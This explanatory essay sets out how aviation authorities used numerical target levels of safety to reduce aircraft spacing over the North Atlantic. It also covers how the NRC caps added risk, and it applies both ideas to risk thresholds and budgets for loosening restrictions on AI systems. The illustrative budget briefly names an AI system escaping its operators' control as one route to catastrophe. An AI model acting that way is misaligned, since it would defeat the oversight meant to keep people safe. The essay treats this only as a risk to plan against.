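# Setting a numerical risk target before loosening restrictions on AI systems: the aviation method and whether it transfers

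## What a target level of safety is and how it was used to bring aircraft closer together

A target level of safety (TLS) is an accident rate that aviation authorities agree to accept before they decide whether to change air traffic rules. Since the 1960s, they have used such targets mainly to decide how close together aircraft may fly. Analysts calculate the accident rate to expect under a proposed spacing, and the authorities approve it only if that rate does not exceed the target. People who build or regulate AI systems face a roughly similar decision when they consider relaxing a limit on a system. The limit has drawbacks every day it is in place, and the harm it guards against may be so rare that experience provides little evidence about it.

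### Why spacing is expensive and hard to test

The separation minimum is the smallest vertical or horizontal distance that air traffic control must keep between two aircraft. Over land, controllers watch traffic on radar and can turn an aircraft that strays. Without radar, they relied on dead reckoning and pilots' radio reports. Distances had to be large because controllers knew little about winds aloft or exact positions, as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL explain in *A Concept Paper for Separation Safety Modeling* (1998). Radar still does not reach most of the North Atlantic, according to *NAT Doc 007* (2026) from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body that sets aviation standards. However, aircraft now broadcast their positions through most of that airspace.

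Wide spacing uses more fuel and reduces capacity. Each day, the winds make one route across the Atlantic the quickest, and most airlines want to fly near it. If parallel tracks are 120 nautical miles apart (a nautical mile is 1.85 kilometres), only three fit within 120 nautical miles of that route. At 60 nautical miles apart, five fit. The remaining flights take a longer route, wait on the ground, or fly lower, where jets burn more fuel. Every workable spacing gives up some safety for economy. The FAA's *Considerations on Collision Risk Analysis for Decision Making in the NAT Region* (1981) pointed out that allowing only one aircraft at a time onto the track system would bring collision risk to zero, but at an exorbitant cost.

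Collisions are too rare for planners to test a smaller spacing by trying it and counting them. For lateral spacing, the distance between side-by-side tracks, the North Atlantic planners chose a target of 0.2 accidents per 10 million flight hours. One collision counts as two accidents, so the target allows one collision per 100 million hours, or roughly one every 150 years at the traffic levels of the time. The FAA estimated that the system would have to run for more than 160 million hours, over 400 years, without an accident before anyone could be even 50 percent confident from the record alone that it met the target.

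That estimate is somewhat cautious. If collisions occur at random at exactly the target rate, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−T/100,000,000), which falls to one half after about 69 million hours. Accumulating that many flight hours would still take a century or more. A spacing ten times as dangerous as the target allows would have about an even chance of producing no collisions in its first decade.

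Authorities cannot observe the collision rate directly, so they therefore calculate an expected rate from spacing, traffic and navigation errors, using a formula called a collision risk model. Analysts can measure the inputs in months, such as how often aircraft stray 30 miles off track and how many others are flying alongside. The result for a particular airspace and year is the collision risk estimate, which authorities compare with the target. ICAO's *Manual on a 300 m (1 000 ft) Vertical Separation Minimum* (2012) defines collision risk as the expected number of mid-air accidents from loss of planned separation, for a stated volume of airspace and number of flight hours. The usual unit is fatal accidents per flight hour. A flight hour is one aircraft in the air for one hour, so a thousand aircraft in the air add up to a thousand flight hours every hour.

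### Lateral spacing over the North Atlantic, 1964 to 1980

In 1964 the tracks lay 120 nautical miles apart. A proposal to cut this to 90 stalled at first because the parties weren't confident that it would be safe. The FAA's 1981 account omits the messy episode between this and the later studies. In January 1966 ICAO agreed to the smaller spacing for high-altitude flights, and on 9 March a British minister told Parliament that 90 miles was the minimum above 29,000 feet (Hansard, 1966).

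Two days later the international federation of airline pilots decided to tell its members to refuse. The pilots thought jets could stray into each other's corridors with the navigational aids they had. *Pilots May Delay Atlantic Flights* (New Zealand Press Association, 1966) reported that the federation's deputy president, Captain J. Bartelski, expected pilots to wait for a 120-mile corridor or fly below 29,000 feet, where a jet from Rome or Zurich might have to refuel in Newfoundland. By August, the 120-mile corridor again applied at all altitudes. Aviation Week (1966) reported that the FAA cited the complexity of a double standard and the burden on controllers of so many requests to change altitude.

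Neither of those reasons is a finding about collision risk, and the two sides had no agreed way to measure that risk. *An A.T.C. Survey of North Atlantic Navigation Problems* (1965) describes a method British analysts had developed for calculating the risk at a given spacing, but airlines, pilots and governments had not yet accepted any such calculation as decisive. ICAO set up the North Atlantic Systems Planning Group in 1965 to secure their agreement. According to ICAO's *Activities of the European Office from 1965 to 1971*, the group organised a very large effort to collect radar data on both sides of the ocean, and the United States stationed radar ships in mid-Atlantic beneath the main routes. The group also built a collision risk model, which analysts call the Reich model, and proposed a target level of safety. In 1968 it used the model to compare spacings with the target and found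 that the existing 120 miles met it but 90 miles did not, given the navigation equipment of the day.

Around 1970, planners found a partial solution. They kept the basic tracks 120 miles apart and added others between them, offset by 60 miles to the side and 1,000 feet in height. In *An Aircraft Collision Model* (1975), Robert Machol judged that the redesigned system had given each side at least as much as it first asked for, with lower costs for the airlines and more safety for the pilots.

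Spacing could not be reduced generally until navigation improved. During the late 1960s and 1970s, airlines fitted inertial systems, which track an aircraft's own movements, and receivers for a long-range radio system called Omega. Fuel prices also rose steeply. In 1975 the planning group wrote a performance specification for 60-mile spacing, which set measurable limits on navigation error. One limit required aircraft to spend less than 0.053 percent of total flight time 30 miles or more off track. According to the FAA, ICAO adopted the specification in May 1976, and it took effect on 29 December 1977.

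The spacing did not change that day. Radar observations, mostly from Shannon in Ireland, did not show that traffic was meeting the limits. ICAO's council had tentatively set 5 October 1978 for a further set of procedures under the specification. It moved the date to 19 April 1979, then in March 1979 deferred it without setting a new one and wrote to governments asking for help with compliance. The supplements to ICAO's *Report of the Limited North Atlantic Regional Air Navigation Meeting* (1976) record these postponements. The council finally chose 30 October 1980, when the lateral minimum fell to 60 miles. The change left unresolved an earlier dispute over how to count certain errors.

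Sixteen years had passed since the first proposal. Controllers reduced the spacing to 25 miles on the main tracks in December 2015, according to the NBAA (2016), a US business aviation association. OPSGROUP, an information service for flight crews, lists a further cut in 2019, to 19 miles for fully equipped aircraft.

### Vertical spacing, 1960 to 1997

Vertical spacing has a separate history because pressure altimeters become less accurate as the air thins. Heights here are in flight levels, which are hundreds of feet on a standard pressure setting, so flight level 290 is about 29,000 feet. The dates come from ICAO's manual unless another source is cited.

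- **1960.** ICAO doubled the vertical minimum from 1,000 to 2,000 feet above flight level 290. The choice of that level owed more to how high aircraft of the period could fly than to any measurement. It became the worldwide changeover level in 1966.
- **1965.** Airlines recorded altimeter readings on 11,000 transatlantic jet flights. The data did not suffice on their own to show that a smaller minimum would be safe, as the Royal Aircraft Establishment's mathematicians reported in *Results of the 1965 flight-deck data collection on height keeping*.
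- **1982.** After the fuel shortages of the 1970s, Canada, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United States and four European countries began coordinated studies. Earlier attempts had failed chiefly for want of a clear method of assessing the risk.
- **December 1988.** An ICAO panel concluded that 1,000 feet was technically feasible up to flight level 410, judged against a target of 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour.
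- **27 March 1997.** The North Atlantic became the first region to use the reduced vertical separation minimum (RVSM), which means 1,000 feet instead of 2,000 between flight levels 290 and 410.

"Technically feasible" meant only that manufacturers could build, and airlines could maintain, equipment that held height accurately enough. The 1988 target covered only technical risk, which comes from equipment error in keeping height. It left out operational risk, which comes from mistakes by crews and controllers and from emergencies such as a sudden descent. The North Atlantic planners had seen such mistakes in the lateral programme and thought they deserved at least as much attention as faulty altimetry. So before the 1997 change they adopted a second target, 5 × 10⁻⁹, for the loss of vertical separation from any cause.

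### The parts of the procedure

By 1981 the North Atlantic programme had run long enough for the FAA to set out its components, in a position paper for the planning group. There are six:

1. **The target level of safety**, agreed in advance. No change to the system may push the modelled risk above it.
2. **The collision risk model**, with its data and assumptions. Because it rests on assumptions, the FAA expected its output to be at best proportional to the true risk, and wanted the assumptions to err towards caution.
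3. **The performance specification.** Analysts work backwards from the target, through the model, to limits on navigation error that an observer can check.
4. **Certification**, which tests a type of aircraft or navigation system before it enters the airspace. It uses a quantity that a few flights can reveal, the ordinary scatter of aircraft around their track.
5. **Monitoring** of real traffic, which looks for the large, rare errors that certification cannot catch.
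6. **The decision rule**, which states how much evidence is enough. It has to limit two mistakes: approving a spacing that breaches the target, and refusing one that would have met it.

The FAA mainly argued that nobody can safely change one of these parts alone. For instance, the limits in the specification guarantee that the target is met only if navigation errors follow the statistical pattern assumed in the model. If analysts decide that some errors matter less than others, the estimated risk falls even though the aircraft fly exactly as before. The old target, which planners had accepted based on the old model's results, then permits more danger than they intended. The argument is strong even for a reader with no view on the 1981 dispute, because a target of 0.2 accidents per 10 million hours is a standard only when combined with a particular way of estimating the accident rate.

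The familiar radar minima, three miles near an airport and five miles farther out, came largely from judgement rather than a numerical risk target. Military controllers in the mid-1940s used three miles mainly to keep two blips from merging on the screen. By 1949 or 1950 Washington National Airport had adopted the same figure after consulting its users; by one recollection that the FAA and EUROCONTROL cite, controllers had suggested a smaller distance and pilots a larger one. Five miles followed in 1953 for aircraft more than 40 miles from the radar, almost certainly because distant targets look wider on the display. An unpublished FAA staff study of the early 1970s stated that the minima had no rationale, but they stayed in use for decades. A rough figure is more acceptable with radar because a controller can see an error developing and correct it. The numerical method was developed for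 flights over the ocean, where safety depended mostly on the spacing itself.

### Loosening a restriction on an AI system

A deployment restriction is any limit on who may use an AI system, for what, or how independently it may act. Like a separation minimum, it increases safety but has a drawback for as long as it is in place: people can do some useful work with the system only slowly or not at all. Loosening means any change that relaxes such a limit, and three kinds of loosening differ enough to treat separately.

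One is wider access. A developer that has offered a model only to vetted organisations now opens it to anyone with an account, or publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make it run) so that anyone can copy it. The number and kinds of people using the model change, even though the model itself may not.

A developer can also weaken a filter. Suppose a second program blocks requests that seem to seek help with a biological weapon, but also blocks some students and vaccine researchers. If the developer weakens this filter, it will block fewer students and researchers but may let more of the dangerous requests through.

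The third kind is removing a human operator, as when a robotaxi company takes the safety driver out of the car or a firm lets a software agent change its live systems without an employee approving each step. The restriction was a person who could notice an error and stop it, much as a radar controller does.

A capability threshold for an AI system is a level of ability that triggers extra safeguards, such as the point at which a model can give a novice substantial help in making a pathogen. It is a proxy for risk, because a capable model causes harm only if somebody misuses it or it malfunctions. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of the harm directly, so it is closer to the target level of safety. It can apply to the total risk or only to marginal risk, the harm that a system or a change adds to a stated baseline. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that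 a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The six parts of the aviation procedure, completed for one airspace and one spacing, amount to a safety case with a numerical target, whereas a safety case for an AI system may not have one.

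## Choosing the acceptable number

No formula can determine how much risk people should accept. Aviation authorities still had to set a number, and they usually started from the accident rate at the time and asked for a lower one.

### From the landing record to the North Atlantic target

The British Air Registration Board, which certified airliners in the United Kingdom, first used this approach in the late 1950s. It was deciding whether to approve equipment that would land passenger aircraft automatically in bad weather, which no country had yet done. According to FAA/EUROCONTROL, the board studied nearly twenty landing accidents, most involving propeller aircraft, and found that airliners had about one accident per million landings. It then required the automatic system to have a predicted failure rate of no more than one in ten million.

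The board reasoned that a new capability should improve on the existing record and must never worsen it. That argument alone gives a ceiling of one in a million. The board added the further factor of ten by judgement, and this margin was useful because a rate estimated from twenty accidents is uncertain by about 50 percent either way. The board also assumed that every equipment failure would be fatal. If pilots could recover from nine failures in ten, equipment that just met the rule would cause only one fatal accident per hundred million landings. But the board knew that this kind of analysis offered little guidance on absolute safety, and valued it mainly for comparing designs.

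In *An A.T.C. Survey of North Atlantic Navigation Problems*, British analysts who studied the region in 1965 also drew on airworthiness criteria and took one in ten million as the acceptable collision risk. The planning group then derived a figure from actuarial data on aircraft accidents. According to the FAA, the group first suggested a range of 0.15 to 0.4 accidents from lateral collisions per ten million flying hours on the track system. It later chose 0.2 because it expected better technology to make the tracks safer.

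The target gained some of its authority when planners first used it and found that the existing 120-mile spacing met it. This tied the modelled number to a system that airlines and pilots already accepted. The FAA called this a calibration of the decision process. If the existing tracks had failed the target, it would probably not have lasted long. A restricted AI system that people already tolerate could be used to calibrate a target in the same way, but only if someone can estimate its risk.

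### Comparison with everyday mortality

Researchers also compared the aviation figures with the risks of ordinary life. In 1975 an ICAO panel used British mortality statistics to estimate that people in the healthiest age groups died at a rate of six per ten million person-hours, according to an FAA/EUROCONTROL report. From 1965 to 1973, there were 10.5 fatal aircraft accidents per ten million flying hours. The two rates can be roughly compared because everyone on board is exposed to the aircraft's risk of a fatal accident. On these numbers, an hour in the air was a little under twice as dangerous as an ordinary hour for a healthy person.

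However, the mortality figure looks too high, perhaps by a factor of ten. Six deaths per ten million hours is about one death per 190 people a year, which is closer to the death rate of Britons aged about fifty at the time than to that of children or young adults. If the figure is 0.6 instead of six, flying was about seventeen times as dangerous as ordinary life, and the comparison supports a much stricter target.

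Several countries carried out a broader study covering manufacturing, railway work, road vehicles, deaths in the general population and several kinds of air accident. They concluded that an appropriate target might be between one and six fatal accidents per ten million flying hours. That total had to cover mechanical failure, collisions and all other causes. The North Atlantic figure of 0.2 for lateral collisions would be between a thirtieth and a fifth of it.

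Mortality statistics can show that a target is not absurd, but not that people agree to it. FAA/EUROCONTROL note that the public accepts much higher risks in many other activities than in aviation.

### The two RVSM figures

The countries that studied 1,000-foot vertical spacing in the 1980s chose targets ranging from 1 × 10⁻⁸ to 1 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour. In the main method, as ICAO describes it, analysts projected worldwide accident data forward to about 2000, so that the target would require an improvement. They then divided the resulting total among the causes of accidents, which gave a share for vertical collisions. Some studies instead calculated how many years would pass between collisions at a given target, and adjusted the target until that interval seemed acceptable.

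From this range, the ICAO panel agreed on 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ for technical risk, close to the middle on a logarithmic scale. The North Atlantic planners later set a target of 5 × 10⁻⁹ for all causes, so if technical risk is at its limit, operational risk can also be as high as 2.5 × 10⁻⁹.

A later draft, EUROCONTROL's *Examples of Derivation of Safety Targets for NAV Application*, works through an example that starts from 129 fatal accidents to large Western-built commercial jets between 1990 and 2002. Analysts sort these by type of accident and phase of flight, correct for trends over time, and adjust the worldwide figures to Europe. They then project the figures to a future year, such as 2015, and lower the permitted rate so that the number of accidents does not rise with traffic.

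If traffic doubles, keeping the number of accidents constant means halving the permitted rate per flight. This is particularly hard for mid-air collisions. According to FAA/EUROCONTROL, most analyses suggest that the number of these collisions grows roughly with the square of the number of aircraft in the airspace. With nothing else changed, doubling the traffic would therefore double the collision rate per flight hour, while the target would require it to halve.

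Of the 129 accidents, 34 were cases in which the crew flew a controllable aircraft into the ground or water, 20 happened on landing, and three were mid-air collisions, counted by the number of these jets involved. Dividing the risk budget among causes in proportion to past accidents would give mid-air collisions 2.3 percent. But a count of three is compatible with a long-run average from about 0.6 to 9, so the proper share could be several times larger or smaller. Taxiway collisions caused no fatal accidents in the period, so the same method would give them no allowance. EUROCONTROL proposed filling such gaps with estimates from less serious incidents that can precede an accident.

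**Working back from a tolerable gap.** If an airspace has H flight hours a year and people will accept one collision every G years, the target is 2 ÷ (H × G), because each collision counts as two accidents. The conversion also works in the other direction. ICAO's *NAT Annual Safety Report* (2025) gives 2.39 million flight hours for the high-level North Atlantic airspace in 2025. At a target of 5 × 10⁻⁹, the permitted number of accidents is

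2,390,000 × 5 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 0.012 a year,

or about one fatal accident in 83 years, which means one collision in about 167 years. ICAO compares the lateral and vertical risks with the target separately, so an airspace that exactly met it in both dimensions would have a collision about every 84 years. Planners who insisted on a thousand years between vertical collisions would need a target of 8.4 × 10⁻¹⁰, six times stricter.

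### Inconsistent targets

Different groups derived these numbers for different purposes, and the results aren't very consistent. In *Radar Inaccuracies and Mid-Air Collision Risk*, Brooker (2004) argued that the target for aircraft en route under radar control was over-cautious. He wrote that the radar target should be 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ if the overall risk budget is divided consistently. That figure also agrees with European guidance on equipment failures that lead to catastrophic accidents. An over-strict target can keep aircraft farther apart than necessary and draw money away from more dangerous problems.

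Other targets were too lax. *Consistent and up-to-date aviation safety targets* (2004) points out that authorities set many of them decades earlier and did not revise them as flying became safer or tie them to a particular future year. Aligning them would make some significantly stricter.

A precise-looking figure can also come from a rough calculation. In *A different Historical Question*, Spriggs (2017), who worked for the British air traffic company NATS, recalled how European authorities had arrived at a target of 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ accidents per flying hour, but no longer had the references. Someone selected a set of accidents and calculated a rate per flight. Someone else applied an improvement factor and truncated the result to 2.31 × 10⁻⁸. They divided this by a conventional flight length of ninety minutes to get 1.54 × 10⁻⁸, then rounded up. If they had assumed two-hour flights, the target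 would have been about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸.

The three significant figures therefore mean little. The number was still useful because it gave everyone the same standard for design and debate. European projects then had to work out how to divide one target for all of air traffic management among its parts. A separate EUROCONTROL document, *TLS Apportionment Method*, addresses that problem.

### How the unit changes the meaning

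A target per flight hour protects each traveller equally, wherever they fly, but it does not limit the total number of accidents. FAA/EUROCONTROL illustrate this by applying an assumed risk of 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ fatal accidents per flight hour to 1995 traffic. The yearly chance of a collision would be 1 in 4,357 over the Tasman Sea, where aircraft flew 30,600 hours. It would be 1 in 160 over the North Atlantic and 1 in 23 over Europe, where aircraft flew 5.8 million hours.

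Authorities could instead set the same yearly chance of a collision for every region. Someone flying over the North Atlantic would then face about seven times the hourly risk of someone flying over Europe, and someone crossing the Tasman Sea would face 189 times the European risk. FAA/EUROCONTROL therefore advise against using a yearly figure alone, but they recommend calculating it alongside the hourly one because the public notices how often accidents happen and may stop flying if they seem frequent.

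The choice of unit can change the conclusion. Suppose airlines replace all their aircraft with ones twice as large and make half as many flights. Deaths in single-aircraft accidents stay the same per passenger trip but double per flight hour. An analyst who looked only at the hourly figure would report that flying had become twice as deadly, although the risk to each passenger had not changed.

### Capping the increase in risk

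A regulator can also limit how much risk a change may add. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does this when the owner of a nuclear plant asks to change the plant's licence, for example to alter the plant's design or operation. Such a request is more like loosening an AI restriction than a new aviation standard is, because the request concerns one operator and one change to a system already in use.

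The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (Regulatory Guide 1.174, 2018) sets out the procedure. It uses two quantities that engineers can calculate from a model of the plant. Core damage frequency is the expected number of accidents per reactor-year that damage the nuclear fuel. Large early release frequency is the expected number per reactor-year that release a lot of radioactive material before people nearby can evacuate. The NRC uses the first as a stand-in for the risk of death from cancer, and the second for the risk of death soon after an accident.

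| Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor-year | Increase in large early release frequency, per reactor-year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁶ | Below 10⁻⁷ | Considers it without requiring a calculation of the plant's total risk |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Considers it only if the plant's totals are reasonably shown to be below 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵ |
| Above 10⁻⁵ | Above 10⁻⁶ | Does not normally consider it |

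The totals of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵ were already in the draft guide that NRC (1997) described. They come from the commission's 1986 safety goals, under which a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to the other risks the public faces.

Besides meeting the numbers, the change must comply with existing regulations unless the owner requests an exemption, keep several independent layers of protection, and preserve safety margins. The owner must also monitor its effects afterwards. The NRC acknowledged that it could have adopted a more generous policy and removed every measure not needed for adequate protection if the measure did little to reduce risk or cost more than its safety benefit justified. It chose not to because its risk estimates were uncertain and new safety problems kept appearing, even in a mature industry.

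The limit on each increase keeps a very safe plant from using up its whole margin in one step. The limit on the total is also needed because an owner could otherwise make many small changes and end up with a dangerous plant. To address this directly, the draft guide also required the cumulative effect of the changes to be small.

### Choosing the harm and the unit for AI

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung made an early case for numerical limits for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. One of their examples, which leaves both numbers blank, takes the same form as the nuclear rule: the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. They argued that risk thresholds were more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate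 reliably. So they advised companies to define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions, as most developers' published policies now do.

To set a numerical risk target, a developer or regulator would first have to choose which harm to limit. A mid-air collision is unusually well suited to a target because it either happens or doesn't, and its severity varies little. The harms from an AI system range from defrauding one pensioner to causing a pandemic, and a single limit covers that range badly. For example, if a regulator limited only the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people, a system likely to cause an event that kills 900 would meet the target.

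One solution is to set a separate frequency limit for each level of severity, with lower limits for more severe events. If the permitted frequency falls tenfold whenever the death toll rises tenfold, the regulator is giving every expected death equal weight. If it falls faster, the regulator is giving more weight to deaths in catastrophes. Aviation regulators could mostly ignore this choice because the death toll of a collision is limited to the people on two aircraft.

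Next comes the unit, and each candidate has a weakness:

- **Per model per year.** This gives a clear yearly total for one model. But a developer that divided a service among four models would receive four allowances.
- **Per user.** This resembles the flight hour when the user is the person at risk, as when a chatbot gives someone bad medical advice. When a user could harm strangers, it lets the permitted danger to those strangers grow with the number of customers.
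- **Per task.** This suits work that carries a similar risk each time. But a task may be one short reply or a day of unsupervised programming, and if the number of tasks grows tenfold, so does the permitted harm.

Distance travelled is a good unit for a robotaxi, because each extra mile adds a similar risk. The danger from an AI system that helps people build biological weapons depends mainly on how many people want to build one and how much the system helps them, so a million more requests for cooking recipes hardly change it. A yearly limit on total risk seems the better choice for such harms, with a limit per task used only where the number of tasks drives the risk.

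### Which baseline to use for marginal risk

A limit on marginal risk also needs a baseline, and the choice can decide the answer before anyone collects data. Consider a developer that wants to weaken its filter on biology questions. It could compare the result with at least three situations:

- the same model with the present filter
- a world without AI models, in which an attacker has textbooks and search engines
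- the models that competitors already offer, including any with published weights

Loosening a filter adds all the risk that the filter was preventing if the baseline is the developer's current system, but it may add none if the baseline is competitors' models and an attacker can already get the same answers elsewhere.

That last comparison can be correct for each developer and still mislead when everyone relies on it. Suppose five developers offer equally capable models that all filter dangerous requests. The first to drop its filter creates nearly all of the additional risk. Each of the other four can then truthfully report that dropping its own filter adds almost no risk. Once all five filters are gone, no single developer can reduce the risk much by restoring its own, although all five could remove the additional risk by restoring theirs together.

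Small steps can add up to a large increase in risk even without competitors. If a developer compares each new version only with the one before, it could accept ten loosenings that each raise the risk by 10 percent, which together would multiply the risk by 2.6. The NRC guards against this by limiting the plant's total risk. The North Atlantic planners had a fixed target and also used the 1968 risk as a baseline. They reasoned that better navigation would keep the lateral risk at the proposed 60-mile spacing no higher than it had been that year.

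A baseline set at a fixed date would prevent the same drift for AI. But conditions also change for reasons unrelated to the developer, such as cheaper laboratory equipment, so analysts would have to estimate what the risk would have been without the model. They would have to do some of that work under any baseline. A fixed baseline, together with a limit on the total, would at least prevent each loosening from being used to justify the next.

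### An illustrative risk budget

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and no authority has adopted them. Suppose a government decides to tolerate a chance of 1 in 10,000 a year that AI systems cause a catastrophe that kills a million people. Five developers operate frontier models. Analysts identify four routes to the harm: a biological attack, a cyberattack on essential services, a system that escapes its operators' control, and the failure of a system on which many people depend. An equal division gives each developer, for each route,

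1/10,000 ÷ 5 ÷ 4 = 5 × 10⁻⁶ a year,

or one chance in 200,000. If each developer's models handle 10¹² interactions a year, the allowance becomes

5 × 10⁻⁶ ÷ 10¹² = 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ per interaction.

That is a billion times smaller than the 5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour that aviation permits, though the two units measure very different things.

The developers' risks are not independent, since one trick for evading filters may work on all five models. The division still works, because the chance that at least one of several events happens can never exceed the sum of their separate chances. If every developer keeps within its share on every route, the total stays within 1 in 10,000, provided the list of routes is complete. Nobody can be sure that it is, because there is no record of AI catastrophes comparable to the 129 real accidents EUROCONTROL used to draw up its categories.

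The equal shares are also arbitrary. One route may be much harder to control than another, and shares can't be based on historical proportions when there is no historical data. If a sixth developer enters the market, every share falls from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to about 4.2 × 10⁻⁶, and the five existing developers may have to tighten restrictions because of a company they don't control. The North Atlantic had one planning group that could make such an adjustment for everyone.

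The figure of 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ per interaction is the weakest part of the budget, because it averages the danger over requests that are nearly all harmless, and no attacker would have an average interaction. Suppose each developer has 200 million users, and one in ten million of them, or 20 people, wants to carry out a biological attack. The budget's share for this route then permits each of them a 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ chance of succeeding with the model's help in a given year. This number is still tiny, but analysts can investigate what a determined person could achieve with the system.

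### Individual and society-wide risk

The same budget looks much smaller when expressed as the risk to one person. If the catastrophe kills a million people out of eight billion, and everyone is equally exposed, a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 a year gives each person a yearly risk of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁸, which is very low by the standards of other industries. The NRC's safety goals, for example, limit the risk to someone living near a reactor to 0.1 percent of the risk from accidents of all kinds, which killed roughly 5 in 10,000 Americans a year when the goals were set. That limit is about 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year, or about forty times the individual risk from the AI catastrophe.

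Yet the tolerance amounts to an average of 100 deaths a year, although in any given year either nobody would die or a million people would. A government may reasonably refuse that even though no citizen's own risk is alarming. FAA/EUROCONTROL suggest expressing collision risk both as a rate for the individual and as a yearly chance for society. For AI, the individual figure is useful when the person at risk is a passenger, a patient or a user. Decisions about harms that could reach millions of people at once should be based on the society-wide figure.

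### Benefits, and who may accept the risk

Aviation planners considered the benefits of closer spacing separately from the safety target. According to the FAA, they generally agreed to give up a gain in safety only for a significant improvement in cost or capacity. The target then limited how much risk they could accept, however much fuel the airlines would save.

In some industries, such as nuclear power, regulators account for cost through a principle called "as low as reasonably practicable". The regulator sets two boundaries. Above the upper one, the risk is intolerable, and the operator must reduce it or stop. Below the lower one, the risk is negligible and needs only monitoring. Between them, the operator must show that reducing the risk further would be impracticable or that the cost would grossly outweigh the gain. An AI developer under such a rule couldn't drop an inexpensive and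 effective filter merely because the remaining risk was below the upper boundary.

Restrictions can cause deaths as well as financial losses. Suppose analysts estimate that relaxing a developer's biology filter would raise the yearly chance of the million-death catastrophe by 5 × 10⁻⁷, a tenth of the developer's share for that route. The expected harm is half a death a year. If the filter has been delaying vaccine research, and relaxing it would save even one life a year, a simple comparison of expected deaths favours loosening.

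The case depends on how good the estimates are. If the true increase is a thousand times larger than estimated, the expected harm is 500 deaths a year, and the developer has exceeded its share a hundred times over. The estimate of the benefit is also uncertain, but an error there usually has a smaller effect, and the developer can correct it as results come in. This difference is a good reason to keep a ceiling on risk that benefits cannot override, as aviation and the NRC do, and to weigh benefits against harms only below it. The level of the ceiling remains a political choice.

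It also matters who makes that choice. Airline passengers face the collision risk, but they also get the cheaper or quicker flight. Their consent is limited, since hardly any have heard of a target level of safety, but they can decide not to fly. Pilots had more power, and their refusal in 1966 helped restore the wider corridor. When an AI developer loosens a filter, it gains customers and its users get a more helpful product, but much of the risk of a pandemic falls on people who have never used the system.

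Koessler and colleagues concluded that regulators should ultimately define risk thresholds, although companies should start the work. The nuclear arrangement is a workable model within one country. The commission sets the goals in public, and a company that wants a change must justify its methods and data. But a pandemic would spread across borders. Over the North Atlantic, the governments responsible for the airspace agreed on one target through ICAO because their aircraft shared the same tracks. A numerical limit for AI catastrophes would need a similar agreement among the countries where the developers work, and some way for the other countries exposed to the risk to object.

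## Calculating collision risk from aircraft spacing

The North Atlantic planning group built its collision risk model on a method that Peter Reich, an analyst at Britain's Royal Aircraft Establishment, published in 1964. Because collisions almost never happen, he broke the event into several conditions that occur often enough to measure.

### From boxes to a collision rate

The model represents each aircraft as a box with the aircraft's length, width and height. For its RVSM calculations, ICAO used boxes 45 metres long, 45 metres wide and 15 metres high. Two boxes touch when their centres are simultaneously within 45 metres along the track, 45 metres across it and 15 metres vertically. Much of each box is empty air around the wings and tail, so the model errs towards caution by counting some near misses as collisions.

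If an aircraft's errors in the three directions are unrelated, the fraction of time that two aircraft overlap in all three is the product of the fractions for each direction, Px × Py × Pz. But the target limits the number of collisions, not the time spent overlapping, so analysts also need to know how long an overlap lasts. In an example from the Australian Airspace Monitoring Agency's *RVSM vertical safety assessment* (2026), an aircraft that takes one minute to pass another, and passes six an hour, is alongside one for a tenth of the time. Analysts can divide that fraction by the duration of a passing to get the number of passings per hour.

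Two aircraft of length λx with a relative speed u along the track take 2λx/u to pass each other. Lengthwise overlaps therefore begin at a rate of Px × u/2λx. A collision happens at the moment the last of the three overlaps begins. One aircraft can run into another from behind, slide into it sideways or sink onto it. Adding the three possibilities gives a collision rate of

Px × Py × Pz × (u/2λx + v/2λy + w/2λz).

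For side-by-side tracks, the lengthwise fraction depends on how much traffic there is, which analysts describe with a quantity called occupancy. It is the average number of other aircraft flying close to a typical aircraft on the neighbouring tracks. The lateral risk from traffic in the same direction is then

N = E × (λx/Sx) × Py × Pz × (u/2λx + v/2λy + w/2λz)

where

- N is the expected number of fatal accidents per flight hour.
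- E is the lateral occupancy, which counts aircraft at the same flight level on both neighbouring tracks, up to a distance Sx ahead or behind.
- Sx is usually 120 nautical miles. An aircraft somewhere in that 2Sx stretch is directly alongside with a chance of 2λx/2Sx, or λx/Sx.
- Py is the chance that two aircraft overlap sideways although their tracks are a distance S apart.
- Pz is the chance that two aircraft at the same flight level overlap in height.
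- λx, λy and λz are the length, width and height of an aircraft.
- u, v and w are the average relative speeds of a pair along the track, across it and vertically.

Traffic in the opposite direction adds a second term of the same form, with its own occupancy and a much higher closing speed. Each collision counts as two accidents, but the formula needs no extra factor of two because each aircraft in a pair is already counted as the other's neighbour.

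Analysts can measure occupancy from ordinary traffic records. *Study of Traffic Packing over the North Atlantic* (Sheil, 1977) used 25 days of control records from between August 1973 and January 1974. For each aircraft that crossed the 20° west meridian, the study counted the others that crossed on adjacent paths within 15 minutes, or about 120 nautical miles of flying. At 300 flights a day, lateral occupancy was 0.378 for aircraft flying in the same direction and 0.0017 for aircraft flying in opposite directions, because most eastbound and westbound flights crossed at different times of day.

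The same-direction figure had been 0.650 in 1967. It fell because the planners added the tracks offset by 60 miles and 1,000 feet, which gave many aircraft a diagonal neighbour instead of one directly to the side. Traffic did not thin out over the period, and the total of lateral, vertical and diagonal occupancy hardly changed, from 1.44 in 1967 to 1.49 in 1973.

Occupancy grows roughly in proportion to the number of flights until the tracks begin to fill. Sheil pointed out that aircraft on one path had to stay 15 minutes apart, so no more than two could fit in a 240-mile stretch. Lateral occupancy therefore can't exceed four, and a forecast that assumed proportional growth would eventually overestimate occupancy, and so the risk.

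### Why rare large errors decide the answer

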